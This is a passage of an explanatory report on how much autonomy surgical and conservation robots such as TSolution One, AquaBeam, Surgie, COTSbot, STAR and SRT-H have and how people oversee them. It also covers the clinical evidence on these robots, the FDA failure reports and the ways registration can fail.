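# Autonomy and human oversight in surgical and conservation robots: what current systems can and cannot do safely

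## What autonomy and human oversight mean for these robots

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments in a patient's body. A conservation robot does physical work on an ecosystem, such as surveying a reef, killing a pest or settling young coral on damaged rock. In both fields, most robots in use work under a person who steers them, approves what they do, or watches and can stop them. Autonomy is the share of the deciding and acting that a robot does without that person, and oversight is what the person still does. An autonomy level grades a robot's autonomy from none to full.

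The pressure for more autonomy comes from a shortage of people to do the work. Surgeons are too few for a growing number of patients, which lengthens waits and reduces access, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. In conservation, reefs and islands can be too large for human crews. *Reconfigurable Robots for Scaling Reef Restoration* (2022) puts the median restored reef at about 100 square metres, less than half a tennis court, and points to the high cost of divers and vessels. Divers also kill coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish by injecting them one at a time, and their depth and time underwater are limited.

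### The six-level scale

Most discussions of autonomy in surgery go back to *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues that proposed six levels of autonomy by analogy with those for self-driving cars. They offered the scale as one possible framework, to start a discussion. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review from July 2026, still uses the scale and reports that no system has reached the top level.

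The editorial gives few surgical examples, so the table below takes some from two later reviews, *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) for levels 0 to 2 and *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) for level 3.

| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon commands every movement and the robot reproduces it | da Vinci, which copies the surgeon's hand movements at a console |
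| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control; the robot guides or restrains the motion | Mako, which constrains the surgeon's movements in joint replacement |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon specifies and starts a task; the robot performs it while the surgeon monitors | AquaBeam, a waterjet that removes prostate tissue within a profile the surgeon identifies on ultrasound |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot works out a strategy; a person selects or approves it; the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for knee and hip implants |
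| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | None; Yang and colleagues offer only the analogy of a "robotic resident", a surgeon in training |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

The largest step is between levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. From level 2 up, the surgeon hands a task to the robot, the robot performs it, and the surgeon takes back control. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handover. An intervention is when a person corrects, stops or replaces the robot during the task. Remote control, in which a person directs every movement from a distance and the robot decides nothing, is level 0. Supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can stop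 it or take over, begins at level 2.

Authors disagree about which level of autonomy to assign to some systems. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for operations without a robot and put remote control at level 1, along with most of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. They put bone milling at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at level 4 and add that a cardiac pacemaker works at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

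Researchers disagree partly about what counts as autonomy. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic behaviour, which is predictable and adapts only slightly to its surroundings, from autonomous behaviour, in which the system replans when conditions change. By this distinction, a robot that mills bone to an approved plan is closer to automatic. Gumbs and colleagues still rate its autonomy as high because the robot, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. A claim of "level 3" or "level 4" autonomy therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

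A robot's level of autonomy also does not measure how dangerous it is, because risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues note. Their level 3 includes both the bone-milling robot and a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, but a mistake harms the patient far more in a hip than in a scalp.

### Surgie, an experiment in remote control

In July 2026 the journal *Nature* published an experiment in which surgeons operated on live animals by controlling humanoid robots. Many readers of the news coverage will have thought the robots were autonomous. One headline, from The Next Web, was *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* said that surgeons had "handed the scalpel" to two robots, which in one procedure "finished the operation solo". Both articles explain further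 down that surgeons controlled the robots.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs. In both, the same senior surgeon sat at a console and moved the instruments through a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot nicknamed Surgie. Surgeons made the small openings for the instruments. They also closed the gallbladder's duct and artery by ordinary keyhole technique, because no suitable clip applier existed for the robot. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside in the first operation, but a human assistant did most of that work in both. UC San Diego describes one of the operations as the work of two humanoids side by side, which the paper does not support.

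The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Work stopped for more than three minutes twice in the first operation and three times in the second. There were also stops of less than a minute, seven in the first and four in the second. These interruptions happened partly because the pig's breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept shifting the ports relative to the robot. The surgeon actively used the controls for 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second. The robot lagged behind the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds, just above the 150 that earlier studies treat as the desirable limit. The team completed both operations without switching to conventional surgery, though the second involved a small bile leak and some bleeding. Four members of the surgical team rated the system's overall readiness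 for the clinic at 2.5 out of 5.

This is level 0 on the 2017 scale. The software itself calculated how the robot's wrist had to move so that each instrument pivoted at its port. Yang and colleagues classify such calculations as level 0, as they do scaling down the surgeon's movements, because the robot still makes the motion the surgeon wanted.

Remote-control experiments mostly provide evidence about a robot's physical abilities. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) used a remotely controlled Unitree G1 to hold the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sphenoid sinus, behind the nose. Their stated aim was to learn whether a humanoid had the endurance and precision to assist, while the operator handled the cognitive demands. The Surgie experiments on two pigs provide the same kind of evidence, and do not show whether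 a robot could find the gallbladder's duct by itself.

### Seeing, planning and acting

A single number for a robot's autonomy also does not show how the work is divided within that robot. An international technical report on medical electrical equipment divides autonomy into four functions, which Nagy and Haidegger (2022) list in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. For a first reading of a claim about autonomy, three simpler questions are enough: who sees, who plans and who acts.

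Two conservation systems show how widely autonomy can vary. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that picks out crown-of-thorns starfish in underwater images during a survey, to assist the marine experts who identify them. According to *Eliminating invasive reef species*, from Queensland University of Technology (QUT), the university's underwater robot COTSbot finds the starfish with its own cameras, navigates the reef and injects each animal with bile salts, a job that divers otherwise do by hand.

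| Robot | Seeing | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgie | Surgeon, through the endoscope | Surgeon | Robot moves, surgeon directs each movement |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon, on ultrasound | Surgeon sets the area to remove | Robot |
| Reef survey detector | Software, with experts | People | People |
| COTSbot | Robot | People set the area, robot steers within it | Robot |

COTSbot does only simple planning. According to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, it searches a set area in straight lines, whereas a diver would wander. But its vision system determines which animals it kills.

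COTSbot is hard to grade on the medical scale. As a tool that performs one task within limits people have set, it sits at level 2. Because it chooses its own targets, it also resembles level 4, where a robot makes the important decisions while an expert supervises. But QUT intends COTSbot to work without a supervisor, untethered and with minimal human interaction after launch. Only level 5 needs no human, and it describes a robot that can do everything a general surgeon can, while COTSbot does only one task.

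The scale fits conservation robots badly because it combines the range of what a robot can do with the absence of a person. A surgical robot would presumably need a wide range of abilities before anyone left it alone, whereas people may leave an underwater robot with a very narrow range alone from the start. Choosing a target also has no counterpart in surgery, where a person has always decided which patient to operate on. For conservation robots, the three questions are more informative than a level.

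### Three ways for a person to oversee a robot

A robot's level of autonomy is separate from how a person oversees it. Lee and colleagues note that a surgeon may supervise at any level of autonomy. COTSbot has operated under all three basic oversight arrangements.

- **A person approves each action.** In early trials a cable joined COTSbot to a boat with a Wi-Fi link. As Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports, researchers looked through its cameras, verified every starfish it identified and approved each injection beforehand.
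- **A person watches and can interrupt.** Once the robot had worked well under approval, the researchers only monitored it. This is supervised autonomy. It is also how a surgeon oversees TSolution One, with an eye on the monitor and the cutting tool, after approving the plan.
- **A person reviews afterwards.** When COTSbot is unsure whether an object is a starfish, it takes a photograph for a human to verify later, and the answer goes into its memory, according to The Engineer's *Robot to save Barrier Reef from starfish vandalism*.

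Writers on military AI call the first two "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Principles into Practice* adds "over the loop" for an operator who has strategic oversight but little detailed control. That term would apply to the operator of a COTSbot on an untethered mission.

The arrangements differ in what they can prevent. Approval can stop a mistake before it does harm if the person sees enough to judge, but it requires someone's attention for every action. Watching prevents harm only if the supervisor notices the mistake and reacts before the action is complete, since an injection can't be undone. Review comes too late for the animal in question and can only improve later decisions. As The Engineer describes it, COTSbot's version has a further gap because the photographs cover only the cases in which the robot is uncertain. If it confidently mistakes another animal for a starfish, it injects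 the animal without sending a query.

### Test settings, learned policies and operating conditions

Medical researchers call a robot's test in vitro if it is done on an artificial model, ex vivo if it is done on tissue removed from the body or on a cadaver, and in vivo if it is done in a living animal or person. Liang and colleagues ran in vitro tests before they operated on pigs. In one, 13 surgeons moved pegs across a training board, taking an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments. The operation Cho and colleagues report was ex vivo.

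The setting matters as much as the autonomy level. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* is about SRT-H, an experimental robot that worked with a good deal of autonomy but had operated only on organs taken from dead pigs. Such organs do not bleed or breathe, and the camera lens does not fog. The SRT-H and Surgie results are not interchangeable, because Surgie worked in living animals but made no decisions itself.

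Conservation robotics has no such fixed vocabulary, but the same question applies. COTSbot's first sea trials, announced by QUT (2015), tested its mechanical parts and navigation in Queensland's Moreton Bay, but not its ability to tell a starfish from other animals on a reef.

Many of the newer robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and sensor readings into robot movements. Engineers often produce one by imitation learning, in which they record people doing the task and train the program on the recordings. Attanasio and colleagues describe an early example that used recordings of hand-sewn sutures to generate a robot's path on an artificial model, with an accuracy of 2 millimetres. Unlike a programmed cutting plan, which an engineer can read line by line, a policy has no written description of what the robot will do when the camera shows something unlike the recordings.

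Any claim about a robot should include its operating conditions, the stated limits within which it is meant to work. These cover anatomy and tissue for a surgical robot, and water, weather, species and place for a conservation robot. COTSbot's operating conditions, for example, include staying within a metre of the seafloor. A success rate measured within these limits does not carry over to conditions outside them.

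### Harm, repair and presence

Surgical and conservation robots require the same judgement, but the harm they can do differs. A surgical robot can hurt one identifiable person, the patient it is meant to help. A reef robot's main danger is non-target harm, which is injury to an animal, plant or habitat it was not meant to affect. COTSbot's developers told Cosmos that they wanted the robot never to mistake another creature for a starfish. Even the right target needs some care, because the crown-of-thorns starfish is a native species that has been part of reef ecosystems for millennia, as *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021) points out. It becomes a problem when thousands gather on one reef.

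Surgical and conservation robots also differ in whether anyone can undo the harm they cause. Some surgical injuries are permanent, but a surgeon on the spot can often limit the damage. The San Diego team dealt with the bleeding in its second pig by suction and cautery, and had decided beforehand when it would abandon the robot and finish by conventional means. An animal injected by mistake dies, although the loss may have little effect on its population. Holding a robot back also risks harm, because a reef that the starfish have stripped takes years to recover.

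A person can nearly always be present in an operating room, but this is much harder under water. In Australian Geographic's *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef*, one of COTSbot's builders explains that the robot does all its processing on board because it has no link to the outside world. Its team expects it to work alongside divers and sees its best use at depths and for durations that divers cannot manage, which means nobody will be there to stop it.

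## Surgical robots in clinical use that carry out steps on their own

Surgical robots on the market already carry out some physical steps of an operation themselves, such as cutting bone to fit an artificial joint, removing prostate tissue with a water jet and harvesting hair follicles for transplants. Related machines treat targets in the brain with radiation or reshape the cornea with a laser. A doctor supervises throughout, so this is supervised autonomy. Most of these machines make few decisions once they start, because the doctor has already approved, on an image or measurement of the patient, which tissue they may treat.

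### What the US regulator has cleared

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They graded each robot from 1 to 5 on their version of the autonomy scale, which counts remote control as level 1. They put 42 robots (86%) at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5.

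| Robot | Level | First cleared | What the robot does by itself | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorPath GRX | 2 | 2012 | Preset movements that help to steer instruments through blood vessels | Steers with a joystick |
| AquaBeam | 2 | 2017 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet | Maps the area to remove, watches |
| Senhance | 2 | 2017 | Moves the camera, points out anatomy | Moves the instruments |
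| TMINI | 2 | 2023 | Corrects a handheld bone tool for the surgeon's hand movement | Holds the tool |
| Mona Lisa | 3 | 2011 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan, positions the needle guide and stopper | Adjusts the plan, takes the samples |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | 2011 | Tracks hair follicles and lines up the harvesting tool with each | Approves the plan, supervises |
| TSolution One | 3 | 2015 | Plans and cuts bone for knee and hip implants | Approves the plan, watches the cutting |

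Only AquaBeam, ARTAS iX and TSolution One remove tissue by themselves. With the other four, a person moves the instruments or takes the sample, and the robot automates a related task. The highest level of autonomy has not risen for years. The FDA first cleared two of the level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, and the more autonomous of the robots introduced since then are all at level 2.

Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Testing data was therefore available more often for the more autonomous robots, but seven devices are too few to establish a firm pattern, and the count does not measure the quality of the tests. Public information about machine learning in these robots is also incomplete. Two manufacturers reported machine-learning features to the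 FDA, while three more advertised such features on their websites but did not mention them in their FDA summaries. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2024 review of ten marketed surgical robots, also notes that little is known about how manufacturers evaluated them clinically.

The review's search ended in December 2023, before the FDA cleared a knee robot from Monogram Technologies in March 2025. Zimmer Biomet (2026) lists the robot among its products and describes it as semi-autonomous. According to MedTech Dive, Monogram planned to place its first robots with influential surgeons to build clinical experience. Zimmer Biomet said in February 2026 that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous version" was in clinical trials. In a later release, Zimmer Biomet (2026) introduced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a new category of technology, but stated in the closing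 note that the phrase stands for an aspirational framework and that no such product is on sale.

With other recent products, the surgeon still holds the saw. Stryker (2026) launched a handheld version of its Mako system in the United States in July, with a saw that adjusts itself to stay in line with the surgical plan. In Becker's ASC's *What it took to become the world's first ASC*, a surgeon who helped design it says the saw makes about 100 fine adjustments a second as long as he keeps it within a centimetre of the planned cut. A new clearance doesn't always add autonomy. For example, THINK Surgical (2026) announced one that allows its TMINI tool to work with another company's knee implant. The FDA now treats autonomy as a separate subject. It has scheduled a workshop for December on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities, Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical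 robots*.

### How a robot cuts bone for a new joint

In a knee replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and caps them with metal and plastic. The implant fits well only if the cuts have the right depth and angle. With conventional instruments, the surgeon pushes a saw through slotted guides. The TSolution One robot makes the cuts itself. It is the successor to Robodoc, a hip and knee robot that dates back to the 1980s. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) classes it as "active-autonomous" because the arm drives the cutter without the surgeon's hand on it.

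1. The hospital takes a computed tomography (CT) scan of the leg, and planning software turns it into a three-dimensional model of the bones.
2. The surgeon chooses the implant and its position on the model, checks the expected result and approves the plan. The plan now defines exactly which bone has to go.
3. In the operating room the surgeon exposes the joint and carries out registration, which matches the plan to the actual position of the patient's body. Typically the surgeon touches a series of points on the bone with a probe, and the software works out how to turn and shift the scanned model so that its surface passes through them.
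4. The surgeon hands over control. The robot moves a rotating cutter along its programmed path and removes only the bone inside the planned boundary, while the surgeon watches the monitor and the tool.
5. The robot stops when it has finished the path, or earlier if the surgeon halts it or its movement-protection program trips. That program suspends the cutting and raises an alarm, according to *Advanced surgical tool*. The surgeon then takes back control, tests the joint, fits the implant and closes the wound.

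Monogram's robot does the same job with a saw instead of a rotating cutter. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, it has a robot arm on a stabilised cart, an infrared camera for tracking, a foot pedal and protective stops. The camera follows markers fixed to the bone. If the leg moves, this kind of tracking lets software update the robot's position relative to the bone instead of just stopping the robot.

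In both designs, the robot works independently in step 4 and little else. The surgeon decides whether the patient needs a new knee, approves the cuts, exposes the bone, keeps ligaments and tendons out of the way and judges how the finished joint moves. Lee and colleagues observe that all current level 2 and level 3 robots control risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will execute. They doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots.

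### How well bone-cutting robots work

The clearest benefit is accuracy. *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* cites earlier studies in which Robodoc produced fewer alignment outliers than conventional methods. Researchers commonly count a knee as an outlier if its alignment is 3° or more away from the target. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study at a teaching hospital, followed a team using an active robot as trainee surgeons rotated through it. The team needed 39 operations before its operating time settled, but alignment on X-rays was accurate from the beginning and did not depend significantly on the team's experience or on who was in it. This is consistent with the robot determining how accurate the cut is, while the team determines how long the rest of the operation takes.

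Better alignment has not clearly led to fewer complications. *Comparative Efficacy and Precision of Robot-Assisted vs. Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2025 meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no significant difference in the total complication rate, whichever robot the surgeons used. Moderate pain was less common with robots (18% against 31%), but damage to the patellar tendon, which runs just in front of the area being cut, was slightly more common (abrasion in 3% against 1%, rupture in 3% against 2%). The meta-analysis also reports "conversion to open surgery" in 10% of robotic cases and 2% of conventional ones. These figures are hard to interpret because a knee replacement is open surgery in either case.

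*Platform‐Specific Learning Curves in Robotic‐Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2026 systematic review, found complication data in 25 studies, but only six had a comparison group. Four of those six reported no significant difference in complications. One reported no complications with the robot and 14 without it, and the other reported 14 repeat operations with the robot and 11 without it. No study found a consistent rise in complications while surgeons were learning the system.

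Robots have a more favourable record in partial knee replacement, in which the surgeon resurfaces only one side of the joint. *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* pooled 21 studies with 5,206 robotic and 13,396 manual operations and found that the odds of complications were about a third lower with a robot (odds ratio 0.66). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data, was 0.44 to 0.99, so the real benefit may be large or close to nothing. The odds of a repeat operation were also lower, and the evidence for this is firmer (odds ratio 0.54, interval 0.39 to 0.75).

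None of these pooled results isolates the effect of autonomy. In the knee literature, "robotic" surgery includes systems in which the arm cuts, systems in which the surgeon cuts while the robot holds the saw in the right plane, and systems that only position a guide. *VELYS robotic‐assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Alton, Severson and colleagues, 2025) reports better accuracy than manual surgery and comparable early outcomes across five sites, even though these were each site's first robotic cases. But the surgeon moves the saw with the VELYS knee robot, so these results are not evidence that a robot can safely cut without a surgeon holding the tool. Patients were also not randomised, and two of the five authors worked for the manufacturer.

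The evidence on hip replacement is older and mixed. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, describes an early trial by Honl and colleagues in which 11 hips (18%) dislocated after robotic surgery and three (4%) after manual surgery. Nine patients in the robotic group (15%) needed a repeat operation, compared with two in the manual group (3%), both because of infection. In another trial in the review, five thigh bones cracked during surgery, all in the group whose surgeons had shaped the bone by hand. A milling robot puts less force on the bone than a hand-driven rasp, but a hip's stability also depends on the surrounding muscles, which are not part of the plan the robot executes.

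There was little long-term evidence on TSolution One when Liow and colleagues reviewed it in 2017. They also listed extra radiation from the scan, longer operations and value for money as open questions.

### Removing prostate tissue with a waterjet

AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate, which squeezes the urethra and obstructs the flow of urine. The prostate is soft, so a plan based on an earlier scan might not match its shape during the operation. AquaBeam addresses this by imaging the gland immediately before and during treatment.

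The surgeon inserts the instrument through the urethra and views the prostate with a small camera inside the urinary tract and with ultrasound. The surgeon outlines the tissue to remove on the ultrasound image and marks the parts to spare. This treatment map serves the same purpose as the approved CT plan in a knee replacement. The robot then moves a high-pressure jet of water back and forth within the outline and adjusts how deep it cuts, while the surgeon watches on ultrasound and can stop it. Once the robot has covered the map, the surgeon takes over again.

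The system needs little registration because the surgeon draws the plan on an image of the tissue as it lies, with the instrument already in place. However, the surgeon has to make the plan quickly, in the operating room. The important safety decision is where to draw the outline. If it is too close to the muscle that holds back urine, the robot will follow it accurately and remove tissue that the patient needs. The jet uses no heat, so it doesn't burn nearby tissue, but it also doesn't seal blood vessels as a hot instrument would, so the surgeon still has to control bleeding.

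### Radiation, lasers, hair and blood samples

Radiosurgery uses focused radiation to destroy a target inside the skull without an incision. The clinical team plans the dose on a scan, and the machine delivers it while a clinician supervises. Gumbs and colleagues consider this the same pattern as bone milling. Both benefit from rigid bone, which in radiosurgery holds the brain in nearly the same place from the scan to the treatment.

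In laser surgery for poor eyesight, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, which means attaching it to the laser to keep it in position. One laser then cuts a thin flap in the cornea and another removes tissue underneath, in a programmed sequence that no surgeon could perform by hand. An eye is not naturally rigid or still, so docking provides the stability that bone already has.

The hair robot ARTAS iX works on a surface that moves. Its cameras track each follicle so that the robot can correct for the patient's movement and line up its tool at the best angle before every extraction. Under a doctor's supervision, it makes many small choices that a bone-milling robot does not, such as which follicle to extract next. A bad extraction ruins one graft. The stakes are similarly low for robots that draw blood, which find a vein with ultrasound or infrared light and guide a needle into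 it. A failed attempt usually means another needle stick. Staff remain responsible for the patient and have to take over when the robot cannot find a suitable vein.

### Why known anatomy makes this possible, and how it fails

In all these procedures, the target stays where the image shows it, or the machine can detect its movement. Bone keeps its shape when the surgeon cuts it, so a robot that has located a few points on a bone can calculate the position of every other point, including those hidden by tissue or already milled away. A programmed path is then enough, and engineers can check it before the operation. Soft organs stretch, bleed and slide when an instrument touches them, so a robot working on them would have to revise its plan continually, as experimental robots attempt to do.

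The dependence on a known position is also the main weakness. Registration software estimates a rotation *R* and a shift *t* that map each point *x* of the scanned model to its place in the room, *Rx + t*. If the rotation is slightly wrong, a point at distance *d* from the centre of the error is displaced by roughly *d* times the angular error in radians. An error of 1° therefore moves a point 10 centimetres away by about 1.7 millimetres. For a knee, the angle itself also matters, because a registration that is off by 3° can produce an outlier even if the robot cuts perfectly.

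Surgeons cannot rely on the software's measure of fit to reveal the problem, because it shows only how closely the model passes through the touched points. If those points were close together, the fit can be excellent there and poor at the far side of the bone. A more informative check is to touch landmarks that were not used in the calculation and see whether the screen shows the probe where it really is.

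A fixed cutting boundary does not protect against registration error. The boundary is part of the plan, so an error that shifts the plan shifts the boundary by the same amount, and the robot stays within limits that are in the wrong place. Detecting the error requires a check that does not depend on the registration, such as a surgeon seeing that the cutter is heading for the wrong part of the bone.

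If the leg shifts or a marker comes loose after registration, a correct match becomes wrong. Robots handle this by clamping the bone, tracking it, or stopping when it moves. The hardware for this has its own risks. The 2026 review of learning curves reported two broken tracker screws and three complications at the sites where pins entered the bone, including infection and fracture. It also reported four failures of a robotic system and four hardware or software malfunctions.

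A wrong plan is harder for a machine to detect, because nothing in the execution looks abnormal. The scan may belong to an earlier stage of the disease, the software may have traced the edge of the bone inaccurately, or the surgeon may have chosen an unsuitable implant position. The robot will still carry out the plan accurately. The safeguard is the surgeon's approval, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the surgeon examines what the software proposes.

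### What reports of failures can and cannot show

Manufacturers, hospitals and patients can report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined such reports for devices that contain AI. Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. TruDi's machine-learning software identifies anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The system is not a robot, because it does not move anything.

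TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, which marketed it, announced in 2021 that the system now included AI. By then the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after injury to a major artery.

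Both stroke patients are suing. Acclarent denies their allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. One lawsuit alleges that the company accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused the injuries, and that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

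If the allegations are right, they matter for robots as well, because they suggest that a person in full control offers little protection from a position error when relying on the same faulty map. Sinus navigation also depends on matching a scan to the patient, and the surgeon in these operations continuously controlled every instrument. According to a court filing, one patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery.

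The rise from eight reports to more than 100 does not give an error rate, because the FDA's reports contain only failures, not the total number of operations. The annual number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year over about three years to about 25 a year over about four. If surgeons used TruDi equally often in both periods, the risk per operation also rose roughly ninefold, but if they used it nine times as often after 2021, the risk may not have changed.

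The true number of failures may also be higher or lower than the number of reports. The FDA cautions that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident, that reports often lack detail, and that it redacts some of them to protect trade secrets. Other incidents never reach the agency. Publicity can change how often people report, and a new feature labelled as AI may prompt them to blame software for what they would once have attributed to the surgeon or to chance.

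A report also does not establish the cause of a problem. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern other problems, such as a broken cable or a patient's underlying illness, or may involve software that nobody suspected. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. The two TruDi strokes followed operations by the same surgeon, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the device from that of the surgeon.

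Recalls are a somewhat better signal, because a company or regulator has to conclude that a product needs correcting. In 2025 findings cited by Reuters, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests some faults in AI-enabled devices become known only after hospitals start using them. However, the figures cover medical devices of every kind, most of which do not perform surgery, and do not show how many patients each fault affected.

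## Experimental robots that operate on soft tissue

Robots that clip, cut or stitch soft tissue without a surgeon controlling them are still experimental. Bowel, gallbladder and blood vessels change shape, so a robot cannot work on them from a fixed plan as it can when milling bone. Researchers have tested these robots on artificial models, organs from dead animals and a few live pigs and rabbits. The robots usually performed a short part of an operation, and people prepared the tissue, chose the starting position or told the robot which stage it had reached.

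### Why soft tissue is harder

Organs change shape when an instrument touches them. They also move with the patient's breathing, and the bowel moves with the contractions that push food along. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists both movements as obstacles, together with variation between patients and the similar textures of different organs. The review compares anatomy to the road in autonomous driving and the surgical instrument to the car. It attributes most of the difficulty to anatomy and predicts that this will delay fully autonomous surgery for a long time.

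Blood also covers the tissue and changes its colour, and instruments that cut with electric current fill the view with smoke. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise the stage of a kidney operation. When blood or smoke hid the view and the surgeon paused, the software sometimes classified the operation as still in an active stage. Training in simulation may help. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that policies trained on randomly varied scenes to tolerate fluid remained robust when blood was present.

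Fat and connective tissue often hide the ducts and arteries that a surgeon has to find before cutting, and pulling the layers apart to find them moves the tissue again. In the chest, the great vessels lie close to the working area, which *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* gives as one reason autonomy is likely to come late there.

A robot working on soft tissue has to keep revising its plan. But every movement changes what the camera shows next, so one poor movement can put the robot in a situation for which it has no good response.

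### STAR: stitching marked bowel in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University, relied on making soft tissue easier to track. In 2022 it sewed bowel together in live pigs by keyhole surgery.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the group's later work, outlines the method. An endoscope combined a near-infrared image, which showed markers placed on the bowel, with a three-dimensional one, and software planned the stitches on the measured surface. A hand-written program moved the robot from one stage to the next. A person approved the plan before the robot carried it out, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review that grades STAR at level 3. The markers served much the same purpose as registration in bone surgery.

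*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four pigs, STAR placed the needle, spaced the stitches and controlled the amount of tissue in each stitch more consistently than expert surgeons did. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals, and the rest needed another try. A finished seam can still be very even after many retries, but each retry takes time and disturbs the bowel again.

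In The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), Krieger compares STAR to a car on a carefully mapped route. He says STAR needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled setting, and followed a rigid plan.

### SRT-H: clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders

Krieger's group then dropped the markers and the fixed plan. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning to train a robot for one phase of gallbladder removal. Before taking out the gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip shut and cut the duct and artery that run to it. The robot was a research version of the da Vinci with extra cameras on its wrists.

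*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim et al., 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube (usually the duct) and cuts it. It then does the same to the right tube (usually the artery). After each clip and cut, the instrument returns to a home position, where a person can load the next clip or change the tool. Each return counts as a separate task.

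Two policies control the robot. Every three seconds, the high-level policy uses the five latest endoscope images to produce an instruction for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. It combines that instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of arm movement. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can read what the robot is about to attempt and overrule it by speaking.

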